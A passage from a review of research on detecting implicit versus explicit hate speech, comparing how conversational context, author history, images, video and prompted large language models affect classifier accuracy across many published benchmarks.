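Xenos and colleagues therefore looked separately at comments whose ratings had changed. For each comment, they calculated the difference between the share of raters who found it toxic without the parent comment and the share who did when the parent was shown. Adding the parent made no visible difference to Perspective's average error across all comments, but it reduced the error among comments where the two shares differed by at least 0.2. Perspective was still less accurate on comments that depended more on context, whether or not it was given the parent. The people who labelled its training data hadn't seen parent comments, so it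 had little opportunity to learn how to use them.

BERT can also estimate, from a comment alone, how much seeing the parent comment would change the comment's rating. In the same study, it ranked comments by their dependence on context with an area under the curve of 0.80. A moderation system could use these estimates to decide when a moderator should open the whole thread.

Menini and colleagues found that BERT scored lower when they added the preceding tweets and used the labels made with that context than when they trained and tested it on single tweets. Its macro-F1 fell from 0.893 to about 0.76, and its F1 on abusive tweets fell from 0.826 to less than 0.58. The scores still fell when both versions of the dataset had the same number of abusive tweets, so the rarity of abusive tweets wasn't the cause.

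But the two scores are based on different labels. Menini and colleagues don't report BERT's score on the new labels without the conversation, so their experiment can't show whether adding it helped or hurt. The experiment does show that the usual test is easier. When annotators see only the tweet, they often label swearing as abuse, and a classifier that does the same is marked correct.

### Replies to news stories

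The clearest gains come from the Argentine study. Pérez and colleagues selected articles about the pandemic with at least two replies containing a listed slur or pejorative expression. Annotators read each article and up to 50 randomly sampled replies to the tweet that linked to it. Of the 56,869 replies, 8,715 were hateful. The researchers fine-tuned BETO, a Spanish version of BERT, and tested it on replies to articles that weren't in the training data. The figures are averages of ten training runs.

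| Input | Precision | Recall | F1 on hateful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | 71.8 | 60.2 | 65.5 |
| Reply and outlet's tweet | 74.8 | 65.3 | 69.7 |
| Reply, tweet and full article | 72.8 | 64.1 | 68.1 |

The outlet's tweet raised both precision and recall, so BETO didn't just flag more replies. F1 varied by less than one point between runs, much less than the gain of 4.2 points. (The study's abstract gives 4.2 as the gain in macro-F1, but that rose by only 2.4 points.)

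The second task used BETO to identify the group under attack. Adding the outlet's tweet as context raised F1 from 52.9 to 69.9 for hate against criminals and from 36.6 to 48.2 for hate against LGBTI people, but only from 74.2 to 76.6 for insults about appearance. An insult about someone's weight is usually clear from the reply itself, but "this is great, an example to others" is hateful only because it answers a report that neighbours had beaten a suspected car thief to death.

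This pattern suggests that context helped more with implicit hate speech, but Pérez and colleagues didn't score explicit and implicit replies separately. BETO may have used the headline as another source of lexical cues. The researchers point out that a word such as "transgender" in the headline gives the classifier a hint about the reply. A classifier could learn that replies to such headlines are often hateful without interpreting the replies themselves. This shortcut could still work on the test articles, which were new but shared many topics with the training articles.

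Recent work hasn't consistently confirmed the gains from context. In *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026) fine-tuned four multilingual models on 7,388 English and Danish replies, with and without the text each reply responded to. Annotators labelled the replies for hate, constructive tone and agreement with that text.

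| Model | F1 on hateful replies, reply only | F1 with the text it answered |
|---|---|---|
| E5-large | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Twitter-XLM-RoBERTa-base | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| mmBERT-base | 0.55 | 0.37 |

The evaluation data contained only about 225 hateful replies, so the changes of one or two hundredths mean little, but the drop for mmBERT is too large to dismiss. Dencker and colleagues also defined hate more broadly than most studies do, counting the degradation of people over political differences.

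Large language models can also use a parent comment differently from people. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) compared replies to toxic comments with other replies. Human raters who saw only the reply labelled replies to toxic comments as toxic 2.48 times as often as other replies. The ratio was 3.36 for raters who also saw the parent, but showing the parent lowered the ratio for all seven language models. Perhaps models rate a rude reply as milder when it follows an even ruder comment, while people recognise that it continues the attack. The study measured toxicity in general, so the results may differ for hate speech.

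### Why the results conflict

An overall score can hide a narrower gap between explicit and implicit hate speech. Suppose a test contains 1,000 hateful messages, 200 of them implicit, and 50 of the implicit ones make sense only in context. A classifier catches 10 of these 50 without context and 30 with it. Its recall on implicit hate speech rises by 10 points, but its overall recall rises by only 2. If the extra text also makes it miss 30 explicit messages that it used to catch, overall recall falls by one point, even though recall on implicit messages still rises by 10.

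The results also depend on what the annotators saw. If they saw only the message, they would label "go break some legs boy" harmless, and a classifier that used the headline to recognise the insult would be marked wrong. The Argentine study avoided this by showing annotators the article. But its classifier without context then had to reproduce judgements that people had made with more information, so some of its errors were unavoidable. Pérez and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest training the version without context on labels from people who saw only the reply.

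Added text can also obscure the message. In the study by Dencker and colleagues, replies averaged 32 tokens (words or word fragments) on their own and 84 with context, so more than half of the input was text that the classifier wasn't supposed to judge. BETO did worse with the full article than with the short tweet. In the experiments by Menini and colleagues, the number of preceding tweets made no significant difference.

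How the classifier receives the context may matter too. Brook and Markov tested this with background notes from a language model, which averaged 78 tokens for a 17-token tweet. Macro-F1 on Latent Hatred was 0.72 without the notes, 0.73 when they followed the tweet in the same text, and 0.75 when the classifier turned the tweet and notes into separate vectors and then joined them. Menini and colleagues found the opposite with an older kind of network, which did better when it received everything as one text.

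When a tweet only reports or mocks an abusive claim, Wiegand and colleagues suggest extracting the claim and training on that alone, which would give the classifier a clean example of abuse. This could help in training, but a classifier that later received only the claim couldn't tell whether the user supported or opposed it.

### Scoring implicit hate speech separately

Ghosh and colleagues designed *CoSyn* (2023) specifically to detect implicit hate speech in conversations. The system turns the message into a vector and combines it with information from the other messages in the thread, the author's earlier posts, and a network of who follows, mentions, reposts or replies to whom. They tested it on six datasets, mostly of social media conversations. Crowd workers read the full conversations and sorted the hateful messages into explicit and implicit ones, mainly by whether a reader needed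 the conversation to recognise the hate.

The table gives averages over the six datasets. "All" includes both explicit and implicit hate speech. The first row is calculated from the published scores of SentenceBERT, a BERT-type model that received only the message.

| Information | F1, all | F1, implicit | Recall, all | Recall, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message only | 58.9 | 45.9 | 68.1 | 49.6 |
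| Message and conversation | 62.3 | 48.7 | 64.2 | 49.5 |
| Message, conversation and author | 70.2 | 56.0 | 70.8 | 58.0 |

The conversation alone didn't increase recall on implicit hate speech, which is surprising because people needed the conversation for most of the implicit messages. The difference between the two recall figures shrank from 18.5 to 14.7 points only because the system caught less hate speech overall. Adding information about the author raised recall by 8.5 points on implicit messages and by 6.6 on all hateful messages. Precision also rose, so the gains didn't come simply from flagging more messages.

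By F1, however, the difference between all hate speech and implicit hate speech grew slightly, from 12.9 to 14.2 points. The results also varied by dataset. The full system outscored SentenceBERT by 18 points on the implicit messages of DIALOCONAN, a dataset of dialogues, and by 5 points overall. On CAD, which contains Reddit threads, it outscored SentenceBERT by 9 points on implicit messages and 26 overall. It also gained almost 15 points on the implicit tweets of Latent Hatred, but that gain can't have come from earlier turns because, according to the paper, the dataset lacks conversational context.

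Most of the other systems that Ghosh and colleagues adapted for comparison also used some kind of context, but most of them did worse than SentenceBERT, which used none.

### Judging a message by its writer

Information about the author can raise a classifier's score for reasons that have little to do with meaning, especially in a dataset like Waseem, where a few accounts wrote most of the hateful tweets. In an early study, Gao and Huang reported a gain of five F1 points from adding usernames and article titles to comments on the Fox News website. Pérez and colleagues object that the study used comments on only ten articles and treated the username as evidence. In their own data, they replaced usernames with a placeholder and checked that no small group had written most of the hateful replies. They found that only 28 users had written more than ten.

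A stricter test would put all of an author's messages in either the training data or the test data. The classifier could still use an author's history, but it couldn't memorise who tends to be hateful.

Even when author information really improves accuracy, using it could be considered unfair. Suppose two people post the same ambiguous sentence, and its wording is ten times as common in hateful messages as in harmless ones. If 20 percent of the first person's earlier posts were hateful, the probability that this one is hateful is 71 percent. If only 0.5 percent of the second person's earlier posts were hateful, the probability is 5 percent. A classifier that flags anything above 50 percent would flag the first post and pass the second. The calculation is correct, but the first person may have meant the sentence innocently.

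Ghosh and colleagues justify using an author's contacts by pointing out that hateful users tend to form communities. But their network also counts replies as connections, and people who argue against hate speech reply to hateful users too. Unless the classifier learns to tell opponents from allies, it may treat both as members of the same community.

Some facts about an author change what a message means, such as whether someone using a reclaimed slur belongs to the group it refers to. A record of earlier hate speech usually only makes a hostile meaning more likely. A platform could use that record to choose which ambiguous messages a moderator reads first, and leave the decision about each message to someone who has read the conversation.

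## Do images, video and sound narrow the gap?

Many posts combine text with a picture or a video, and a classifier that receives only the text misses what the picture or video adds. Giving classifiers the whole post has raised overall accuracy on memes and videos, but there is little evidence that it narrows the gap between explicit and implicit hate speech. Most studies don't score the two separately. In one study that does, a classifier given text, images and sound labelled far more implicit videos correctly than a text-only version, but both versions missed the same number of hateful videos.

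### What an image can add

An image can supply what an ambiguous text leaves out, such as who "they" are or whether a compliment is sincere, much as an earlier comment in a conversation can.

An image and text together can also express hostility that neither has alone. *Deciphering Implicit Hate* mentions a photograph of Muslims at prayer with the words "Woken up yet?". The photograph is harmless, and so are the words, which could appear under a picture of a sleepy cat. This is a further kind of implicitness, because even a reader who knew every stereotype and code word couldn't find the hostility in the text alone.

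People often use both the text and the image to judge a post. The study's annotators labelled 2,329 tweets as hate speech, a reply opposing it, or a reclaimed slur. They relied on text and image together for 61 percent of these tweets, on the text alone for 38 percent and on the image alone for 1 percent.

### Ways of combining text and image

The simplest method is to run a text classifier and an image classifier separately and average their scores. An example from Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020), in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, shows the limits of this. "Love the way you smell today" is a compliment over a picture of roses and an insult over a picture of a skunk. "Look how many people love you" becomes an insult over a tumbleweed in an empty landscape. (Both are merely mean, since they attack no identity group.)

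Averaging a meme's text and image scores can reflect how suspicious each part is, but not which combinations are hostile. It can still get the skunk meme right. Suppose the compliment about smell and the skunk each score 0.6, the roses score 0.1, and the system flags any average above 0.5. The skunk meme averages 0.6 and the roses meme 0.35, so the system flags only the insult. But the tumbleweed also needs a high score, say 0.6, for the system to flag the other hostile meme. The system would then also flag the compliment about smell over a tumbleweed, which is puzzling but not hostile.

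Another method joins the text's vector and the image's vector, then classifies the result with a small network. A joint encoder combines text and image earlier by taking the words and the image's regions as one sequence, so every layer can use the skunk when computing the vector for "smell".

Vision-language models work in a similar way on a larger scale. *Beyond Hate* (2026) describes how such a model converts an image into visual tokens, which a large language model processes together with the text. The researchers then prompt the model to answer "Hateful" or "Neutral". It can do this without task-specific training, although many researchers also fine-tune it.

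### Harmless versions of hateful memes

Kiela and colleagues at Facebook built the Hateful Memes dataset so that a classifier would need both the text and the image to judge a meme. They started with more than a million images from public groups and reduced them to about 46,000 candidate memes. They removed memes with slurs, because a slur makes a meme hateful through its text alone. Annotators then recreated the memes with licensed stock photographs that kept the original meaning, and other annotators rated how hateful the new memes were.

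For each hateful meme, the annotators tried to make one harmless version by changing only the image and another by changing only the text. In the skunk example, one version puts the compliment over roses, and the other keeps the skunk but changes the text to "skunks have a very particular smell". A text-only classifier must give both memes with the compliment the same label, so it gets one wrong. An image-only classifier has the same problem with the two skunk memes.

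The finished dataset has 10,000 memes. In the test set, 40 percent of the memes are hateful only when the text and image are combined, and 10 percent are hateful through one part alone, almost always the text. Another 20 percent are versions made harmless by a new image, and 20 percent are versions made harmless by a new text. The remaining 10 percent are unrelated harmless memes.

If the test set includes the hateful original of every harmless version, a text-only classifier can label at most 80 percent of the memes correctly, because it must make one error for each changed image. The same limit applies to an image-only classifier. The actual scores were much lower. The table gives averages over three training runs, except for the human results.

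| Classifier | Accuracy | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 52.7% | 0.537 |
| Text only (BERT) | 62.8% | 0.690 |
| Average of text and image scores | 63.2% | 0.693 |
| Joined vectors | 61.5% | 0.678 |
| Joint encoder (Visual BERT) | 66.7% | 0.744 |
| Visual BERT, also pretrained on images with captions | 69.5% | 0.754 |
| People | 84.7% | – |

Averaging the scores added almost nothing to the text-only result, as the tumbleweed example would suggest, while the best joint encoder added nearly seven points. That encoder still scored 15 points below the human annotators, who were trained but not experts. The annotators disagreed with the official labels on about one meme in seven, so some of the remaining errors may come from disputed labels.

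These scores don't measure the gap between explicit and implicit hate speech. Removing slurs took out much of the explicit hate speech, and Kiela and colleagues didn't score memes with hateful text separately from those that depend on the combination of text and image. Classifiers that use both text and images did better than text-only ones on this mostly implicit task, but they might have had the same advantage on explicit memes.

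### Meme scores since 2020

Facebook also ran a competition with new test memes. *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020) explains that some of the harmless ones were especially difficult because the organisers had chosen them for having fooled Visual BERT. According to DrivenData's *Hateful Memes* page, the competition attracted more than 3,000 participants. The top five entries had an area under the curve of 0.79 to 0.84 and an accuracy of 70 to 75 percent, compared with less than 65 percent for the best of Facebook's own classifiers.

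*Learn Before You Judge* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares recent vision-language models on the Hateful Memes dataset. It leaves out closed models such as OpenAI's because safety filters may block answers about very harmful memes.

| System | Size (parameters) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, prompted only | 3 billion | 63.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, fine-tuned to explain and then label | 3 billion | 67.0% |
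| Qwen2.5-VL, fine-tuned to give only the label | 3 billion | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, trained in three stages | 3 billion | 80.2% |
| ALARM, no training | 72 billion | 75.8% |
| RA-HMD, fine-tuned | 7 billion | 80.8% |
| MemeReason, fine-tuned | 8 billion | 81.2% |

The best accuracy is therefore at least 81.2 percent, within four percentage points of the human accuracy reported in 2020. Training seems to matter more than size, since the small model with three-stage training outperformed a model 24 times as large that had no such training.

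The three stages come from Xu and colleagues. They first had a language model look up each training meme's background on Wikipedia, such as a historical event it alludes to, and explain how the text and image produce the meaning. They then trained Qwen to reproduce these explanations, next to predict the labels, and finally gave it more training on the memes it classified with the least confidence. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy rose by eight points on Hateful Memes but by less than two on each of two other datasets, one of misogynous memes and one of memes about LGBTQ+ people. If missing background knowledge were the main obstacle on all three datasets, the gains would probably have been more similar.

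Prompted commercial models also make many errors. In *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate of several models on 354 memes labelled harmful or harmless. It classified 78.8 percent correctly without task-specific training, while Kimi K2.6 ranked the memes only slightly better than chance. Newer models have come out since. In *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2025), a fine-tuned Qwen model with 7 billion parameters was 83.9 percent accurate on a different dataset, MemeMind.

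All of these are overall scores. *From Recognition to Reasoning* suggests that general-purpose models struggle particularly with memes that rely on metaphors, cultural knowledge or unstated links between text and image, but its accuracy figure combines those memes with the rest.

### A dataset where images added nothing

Images helped much less on MMHS150K, an earlier dataset of 150,000 tweets with pictures. Gomez, Gibert and colleagues (2019) collected the tweets for *Exploring Hate Speech Detection in Multimodal Publications* by searching for 51 terms common in hate speech. Three crowd workers labelled each tweet after seeing its text and image, and about a quarter of the tweets got the label "hate".

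The researchers compared a text classifier, an image classifier and three designs that combined the two, on a test set with equal numbers of hateful and harmless tweets.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 56.8% | 0.589 |
| Tweet text only | 68.3% | 0.732 |
| Text and image, joined vectors | 68.4% | 0.734 |
| Text and image, joined at each position in the image | 68.5% | 0.732 |
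| Text and image, with text-dependent image filters | 68.2% | 0.731 |

The image-only classifier did better than chance, so the images contained some information. But the combined classifiers relied almost entirely on the text. Gomez and colleagues give three possible reasons: the labels were unreliable, the links between text and image were too varied to learn, and the dataset had too few examples of hate that depends on both.

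The keyword search probably contributed to all three. Every tweet in the dataset contains a listed term, so a tweet like "Woken up yet?" over a photograph of people praying would be excluded. The search also made it easy to label tweets by whether they contained a slur. Gomez and colleagues noticed that several workers labelled tweets as hateful just because they spotted a slur, and discarded answers given in under three seconds. If the labels largely follow the words, a classifier gains little from using the image.

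Images should still help with reclaimed slurs, because a picture sometimes shows who is speaking. The tweets that the image-only classifier rated least hateful had portraits of people from minorities, which Gomez and colleagues attribute to the friendly use of slurs within those groups. Such portraits are useful evidence, but a classifier that treats a portrait of a Black person as a sign of harmlessness would also misjudge a racist remark that someone else posts with one.

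### Explicit and implicit tweets with images

*Deciphering Implicit Hate* compared the two kinds of hate speech directly, using 5,000 tweets from MMHS150K. Trained annotators relabelled the tweets, which crowd workers had labelled originally. Half of the tweets were chosen at random, and the other half came from a search for 17 terms, such as "wall", "illegal" and "muslim", meant to find more covert hate. The training data didn't include the labels "explicit" and "implicit". The table shows how many of the 502 test tweets the classifiers labelled correctly.

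| Classifier | Explicit hate speech (66) | Implicit hate speech (119) | Not hateful (317) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 27.3% | 37.0% | 76.0% |
| Text only (RoBERTa) | 86.4% | 94.1% | 67.8% |
| Text and image (joint encoder) | 83.3% | 89.9% | 73.2% |

All the classifiers did better on implicit than on explicit hate speech, the reverse of the usual gap. The study suggests this is because implicit hate speech was more common in the training data. The 17 search terms could be another reason. If most tweets with a hashtag about building the wall are hateful, a classifier can catch them by the hashtag. But slurs are weak evidence here because the original search also collected harmless uses of them. The difference is also small in absolute numbers, with RoBERTa missing nine explicit tweets and seven implicit ones.

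Adding the image didn't help with implicit hate speech. The combined classifier missed 12 implicitly hateful tweets, five more than RoBERTa. It also missed two more explicitly hateful tweets than RoBERTa did. Its overall accuracy was higher (78.5 against 76.5 percent) because it labelled 17 more of the non-hateful tweets correctly. An image can evidently lead the classifier to treat hostile-sounding text as harmless, sometimes wrongly.

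A better comparison would keep the image the same. In *SAFE-MEME*, Nandi, Sharma and Chakraborty (2024) built a set of 1,238 memes in which each image appears with three captions, one explicitly hateful, one implicitly hateful and one harmless. One picture has the harmless caption "It was a tragic fate" and an implicitly hateful one saying that she should have stayed at home. An image-only classifier can't tell the three versions apart, and differences between pictures can't explain a gap between explicit and implicit scores. But a language model wrote many of the captions. The annotators also counted memes as explicit if they contained hateful words or phrases, so a word list could separate many of the explicit memes from the others.

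### Speech, sound and moving pictures

A video can express hostility through tone of voice, music or editing. On HateMM, a collection of 1,083 videos from the platform BitChute, text, sound and images all help detection. A classifier in *Towards a Robust Framework for Multimodal Hate Detection* (2025) had an F1 of 0.786 with text alone, 0.803 with sound and images, and 0.848 with all three. *CLARA* (2026) likewise reports that removing any source hurt performance across several video datasets, and that removing text hurt it most overall. HateMM's labels are only "hate" and "non-hate", so the F1 scores don't show whether the added information helped with explicit hate, implicit hate or both.

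*ImpliHateVid* (Rehman, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) labels implicit and explicit hate separately. Of its 2,009 videos, collected from BitChute and a similar platform, Odysee, 509 contain implicit hate, 500 contain explicit hate and 1,000 contain no hate. The system turns each video's transcript, 100 frames and soundtrack into vectors. Contrastive training then moves the vectors of videos with the same label closer together, first with all three sources combined and then with pairs of sources. The system also uses the emotional tone of the transcript and automatically generated image captions.

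They tested versions with fewer sources on 106 implicit, 94 explicit and 201 harmless videos, using three labels. The last two columns are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Input | Implicit recall | Explicit recall | Hateful videos labelled harmless | Harmless videos flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.23 | 0.74 | 45 | 22 |
| Images | 0.25 | 0.72 | 42 | 28 |
| Sound | 0.42 | 0.61 | 51 | 44 |
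| Text and sound | 0.31 | 0.69 | 49 | 27 |
| Sound and images | 0.26 | 0.79 | 40 | 26 |
| Text and images | 0.16 | 0.55 | 59 | 64 |
| Full system | 0.67 | 0.49 | 45 | 21 |

The full system has almost three times the implicit recall of the text-only version, and it reverses the gap. Rehman and colleagues take this as evidence that combining the sources reveals implicit hate. But the full system was no better at separating hateful videos from harmless ones. Both versions labelled 45 of the 200 hateful videos harmless, and they flagged almost the same number of harmless videos. They differed in how they sorted the videos they flagged, with the text-only version calling 125 explicit and 52 implicit, and the full system calling 67 explicit and 109 implicit.

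It may still have caught more implicit videos and missed more explicit ones, since the published figures don't show which hateful videos each version labelled harmless. Sound seems to be the most useful single source for implicit videos, but the sound-only version also flagged twice as many harmless videos as the text-only one. Text and images together did worse than either alone on all three classes. Adding information shouldn't make the results worse, so the training was probably unstable and the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

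Rehman and colleagues also trained their system with only two labels. It classified 87.5 percent of the videos correctly, compared with 69.1 percent for BERT using the transcripts. This is better evidence that video helps, though their system also uses a different text model from BERT. They don't report how many explicit and implicit videos the two-label system detected.

Some of the labels are debatable too. Their example of an implicitly hateful video claims that liberals get away with political violence. Many definitions of hate speech would exclude this video because it targets a political group.

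In the newest study, *Beyond the Explicit* (2026), Li, Yu and colleagues separate hate from a different kind of implicit harm. They labelled 7,110 short videos, including discriminatory ones and ones that promote harmful values indirectly, for example by presenting a pregnancy as a reason to leave one's partner. Their system uses the vision-language model Qwen3-VL to assign each video a rough category and then check it more closely against that category's rules. It also gives the model written descriptions of background sounds and the speaker's emotions.

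| System | F1, discriminatory videos | F1, indirectly harmful videos |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL with frames and transcript | 69.1 | 25.1 |
| Full system without emotions and sounds | 65.9 | 48.9 |
| Full system | 80.8 | 55.3 |

Descriptions of emotions and sounds added 15 points for discriminatory videos and six for indirectly harmful ones. In a separate comparison, asking the model in two rounds instead of one added about six points for each kind of video. Even so, the full system labelled only 73 of the 172 indirectly harmful videos correctly. The two classes are similar in size, so rarity doesn't explain the difference in F1 between them. But that difference doesn't measure the explicit–implicit gap, because the classes differ in subject and the discriminatory videos may include implicit hate speech.

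### Shortcuts in captions and pictures

A classifier that combines text and images can still rely on a few words. On Hateful Memes, text-only BERT achieved about two thirds of the best joint encoder's improvement over chance (12.8 points versus 19.5). *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020) also notes that many early classifiers focused on the text.

Some harmless memes pair the text of a hateful meme with a new image, which makes certain words of little use to a classifier. "Dishwasher", which some memes use as an insult for women, is among the most frequent words in the hateful memes, but it is just as prominent in these harmless versions.

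But the same design introduced another shortcut. According to *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes*, annotators made most hateful memes harmless by replacing the text with a description of the image. A classifier could learn that a meme is usually harmless when its caption describes its image. Doing this requires both text and image, so the classifier would beat the text-only and image-only classifiers without needing to recognise hostility.

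Comparisons with image-only classifiers can also be misleading, because an "image-only" score may depend partly on slurs or group names in the caption. In *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025), the image-only version of CLIP, a model that represents images and text, did much better on memes than the text-only version. The paper attributes this to CLIP's ability to read the words printed on the picture. It also found the same memes in both the training and test data of Harm-P, a dataset about US politics, which let a classifier score well by recognising pictures it had already seen.

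Videos have their own artifacts. In ImpliHateVid, harmless videos average 175 transcribed words, implicitly hateful ones 85 and explicitly hateful ones 80. A system could separate many hateful videos from harmless ones by word count, although this wouldn't help it tell implicit from explicit hate. Rehman and colleagues don't report a test with transcripts of equal length.

Researchers could use the matched memes for a stricter test than overall accuracy by counting how often a classifier labels a hateful meme and both of its harmless versions correctly. In a test made up only of such trios, a classifier with 80 percent accuracy could get as few as 40 percent of the trios entirely right if its errors were spread out, or as many as 80 percent if they were concentrated in a few trios. The errors would also help show what the classifier relied on. If it flagged the compliment over both the skunk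 and the roses, that would suggest it had reacted to the words, while flagging both skunk pictures would suggest it had reacted to the animal.

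## Do large language models still find explicit hate easier?

In tests published in 2025 and 2026, prompted large language models still usually caught more explicit than implicit hostility. The gap had almost disappeared for one strong model on English jokes, but it was wide on Arabic jokes, memes and hostile arguments that sound reasonable.

Large language models have two likely advantages over a fine-tuned BERT. They have learned from far more text, including explanations of stereotypes, historical events and coded terms that no hate speech dataset covers. They can also write out what a message implies before labelling it. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, give the example "Just look at the neighborhood's crime rate since they moved in." A model might first write that "they" probably means an ethnic minority and that the speaker blames them for crime, then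 classify that open accusation instead of the original hint. But a model can also write out an implication that nobody intended, which would cause a false alarm.

### The newest published comparisons

*Harm or Humor* (Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 2,000 English and 1,000 Arabic jokes. Seven annotators labelled each joke as safe or harmful, and each harmful joke as explicit or implicit. The models only had to choose between "safe" and "harmful". The figures for safe jokes are calculated from the published accuracy.

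| Model | English: implicit caught | English: explicit caught | English: safe flagged | Arabic: implicit caught | Arabic: explicit caught | Arabic: safe flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.9% | 90.4% | 8% | 71.9% | 85.6% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 78.7% | 79.4% | 5% | 47.1% | 65.6% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.3% | 57.3% | 1% | 47.8% | 69.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.4% | 69.4% | 4% | 62.4% | 77.8% | 6% |
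| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 75.1% | 83.3% | 5% | 43.1% | 61.7% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82.8% | 95.7% | 19% | 55.1% | 77.2% | 19% |

GPT-5.2's gap of 2.5 points in English could easily be due to chance, because the test has only 281 explicit English jokes, but its gap of almost 14 points in Arabic is too large to be chance. Every model in the table had a gap of at least 13 points in Arabic, which suggests that the models lack knowledge of Arab culture or understand Arabic dialects less well.

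Both Gemini models caught more implicit than explicit jokes in English, possibly because of how the jokes were labelled. The annotation guideline treats sexual, violent and religious themes as potentially harmful, and one joke labelled explicit is a pun about a student who takes Viagra before an exam. A model that doesn't flag this joke hasn't necessarily missed any hate. For the same reason, the test measures how well models detect harmful humour more than how well they detect hate speech.

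Text jokes also seem to be easier for models than memes. GPT-5.2 caught 88.5 percent of explicit English memes but only 49.7 percent of implicit ones.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro are the newest models for which we found a comparison of explicit and implicit hate speech detection. Their developers have since released stronger models, for which the gap is unknown.

*SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) varies how openly a text expresses a hostile opinion while keeping the opinion the same. It starts with 4,745 hateful posts from existing datasets. For each post, language models wrote an argument that leads to the same conclusion but sounds reasonable, for example by appealing to public safety. One further version names the group only indirectly, and another also veils the hostility. The table shows how many of the texts each model flagged.

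| Model | Original posts | Reasoned arguments | Indirect group names | Veiled hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT5-mini | 91.6% | 70.4% | 49.4% | 49.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83.0% | 35.7% | 18.4% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.5% | 72.8% | 53.9% | 23.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78.7% | 48.9% | 28.6% | 10.7% |
| HateRoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 68.9% | 12.3% | 3.5% | 3.3% |

The language models kept more of their recall than HateRoBERTa, a fine-tuned classifier, but they all lost a lot. Some of the loss is reasonable, because people didn't always see the intended hostility in the rewritten texts either. Three annotators checked 500 texts of each of the three rewritten kinds and found it in 85, 76 and 64 percent of them. Even if every text GPT5-mini flagged was one that people would also accept as hostile, it caught at most 83, 65 and 78 percent of the hostile texts, compared with 91.6 percent of the original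 posts.

The original posts aren't all explicit, since some come from Latent Hatred, so the drop doesn't exactly measure the gap between explicit and implicit hate. The test also contains no harmless texts, so a model that flagged everything would get a perfect score. This makes it risky to rank the models by these figures.

### Smaller models on AbuseEval and HateCheck

In *Exploring Implicit Abusive Speech Detection*, Gerritsen (2025) compared fine-tuned BERT with a prompted 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on AbuseEval's 860 test tweets. Gerritsen tried five prompt styles with different numbers of labelled examples. The table gives F1 for three labels and includes only Qwen prompts without examples.

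| Classifier | Explicit | Implicit | Not abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on AbuseEval | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| BERT, trained on AbuseEval and Latent Hatred | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5, plain question | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5, explaining its answer and considering the target | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5, explaining its answer with the six classes from Latent Hatred | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.85 |

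BERT with the extra training data did best on implicit abuse, though its lead over Qwen is small for a test with only 72 implicit tweets. Giving Qwen definitions of the three labels lowered its macro-F1 from 0.47 to 0.40. Gerritsen picked the best prompts by their scores on the test tweets, which slightly inflates Qwen's results.

Qwen's gap in F1 is smaller than BERT's, mostly because Qwen did so badly on explicit abuse. With the prompt about targets, its recall was 0.41 on explicit tweets and 0.35 on implicit ones, a gap of six points. But Qwen labelled 35 of the 106 explicit tweets "implicit". If either abusive label counts as a detection, it caught 74 percent of the explicit tweets and 47 percent of the implicit ones, and it flagged 16 percent of the harmless ones. Asking for three labels therefore hid most of the gap here, whereas on ISHate it had exaggerated the gap.

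In *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, Dragomir (2026) tested Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion) on HateCheck Extended, which adds detailed labels to HateCheck's 3,728 sentences. Each prompt contained one of seven definitions of hate speech, some based on platform rules and one on Croatian criminal law. The table shows Llama 3's lowest and highest accuracy across the definitions.

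| Sentences | Classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Hate with a slur | 85–98% |
| Implicit derogation | 81–89% |
| Denial of hate | 49–69% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 38–65% |
| Condemning hate by referring to it | 13–33% |
| Condemning hate by quoting it | 3–34% |

Llama 3 classified explicit hate well under every definition, and it was only one to nine points worse on implicit derogation. But it also flagged as hateful at least two thirds of the sentences that quote hate to condemn it, such as "Statements like 'women are scum' are deeply hurtful." It did no better on these than the BERT models from 2020. Over the whole test, it flagged 32 to 47 percent of the harmless sentences. A model that flags this much will also catch most implicit hate, so the small gap between explicit and implicit hate is weak evidence that it detects what the sentences imply.

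The choice of definition affected the kind of error more than overall accuracy, and its effect depended on the model. With the Croatian definition, Llama 3 flagged more harmless sentences than with any other definition, while Qwen became less likely to flag sentences and missed 469 of the 2,563 hateful ones. Llama 3 misclassified 355 sentences under all seven definitions, and 195 of these quoted or mentioned hate in order to condemn it.

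### Does writing out the implication help?

If models miss implicit hate because they don't complete the reasoning, giving them the missing steps should help. Su and colleagues tested this by adding the unstated premise of each text to the prompt. Qwen3-4B's recall on the texts with veiled hostility rose from 23.0 to 92.4 percent. When they also added the general rule that connects the premise to the conclusion, recall rose to 94.2 percent.

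Su and colleagues conclude that the models can recognise hate but fail to reconstruct the argument. That may be right, but the added premise can be an open accusation, such as that a group harms the community, so the model may have detected only the explicit hostility in the premise. A fairer test would have the model write the premise itself and would include harmless texts to see how often it invented a hostile one.

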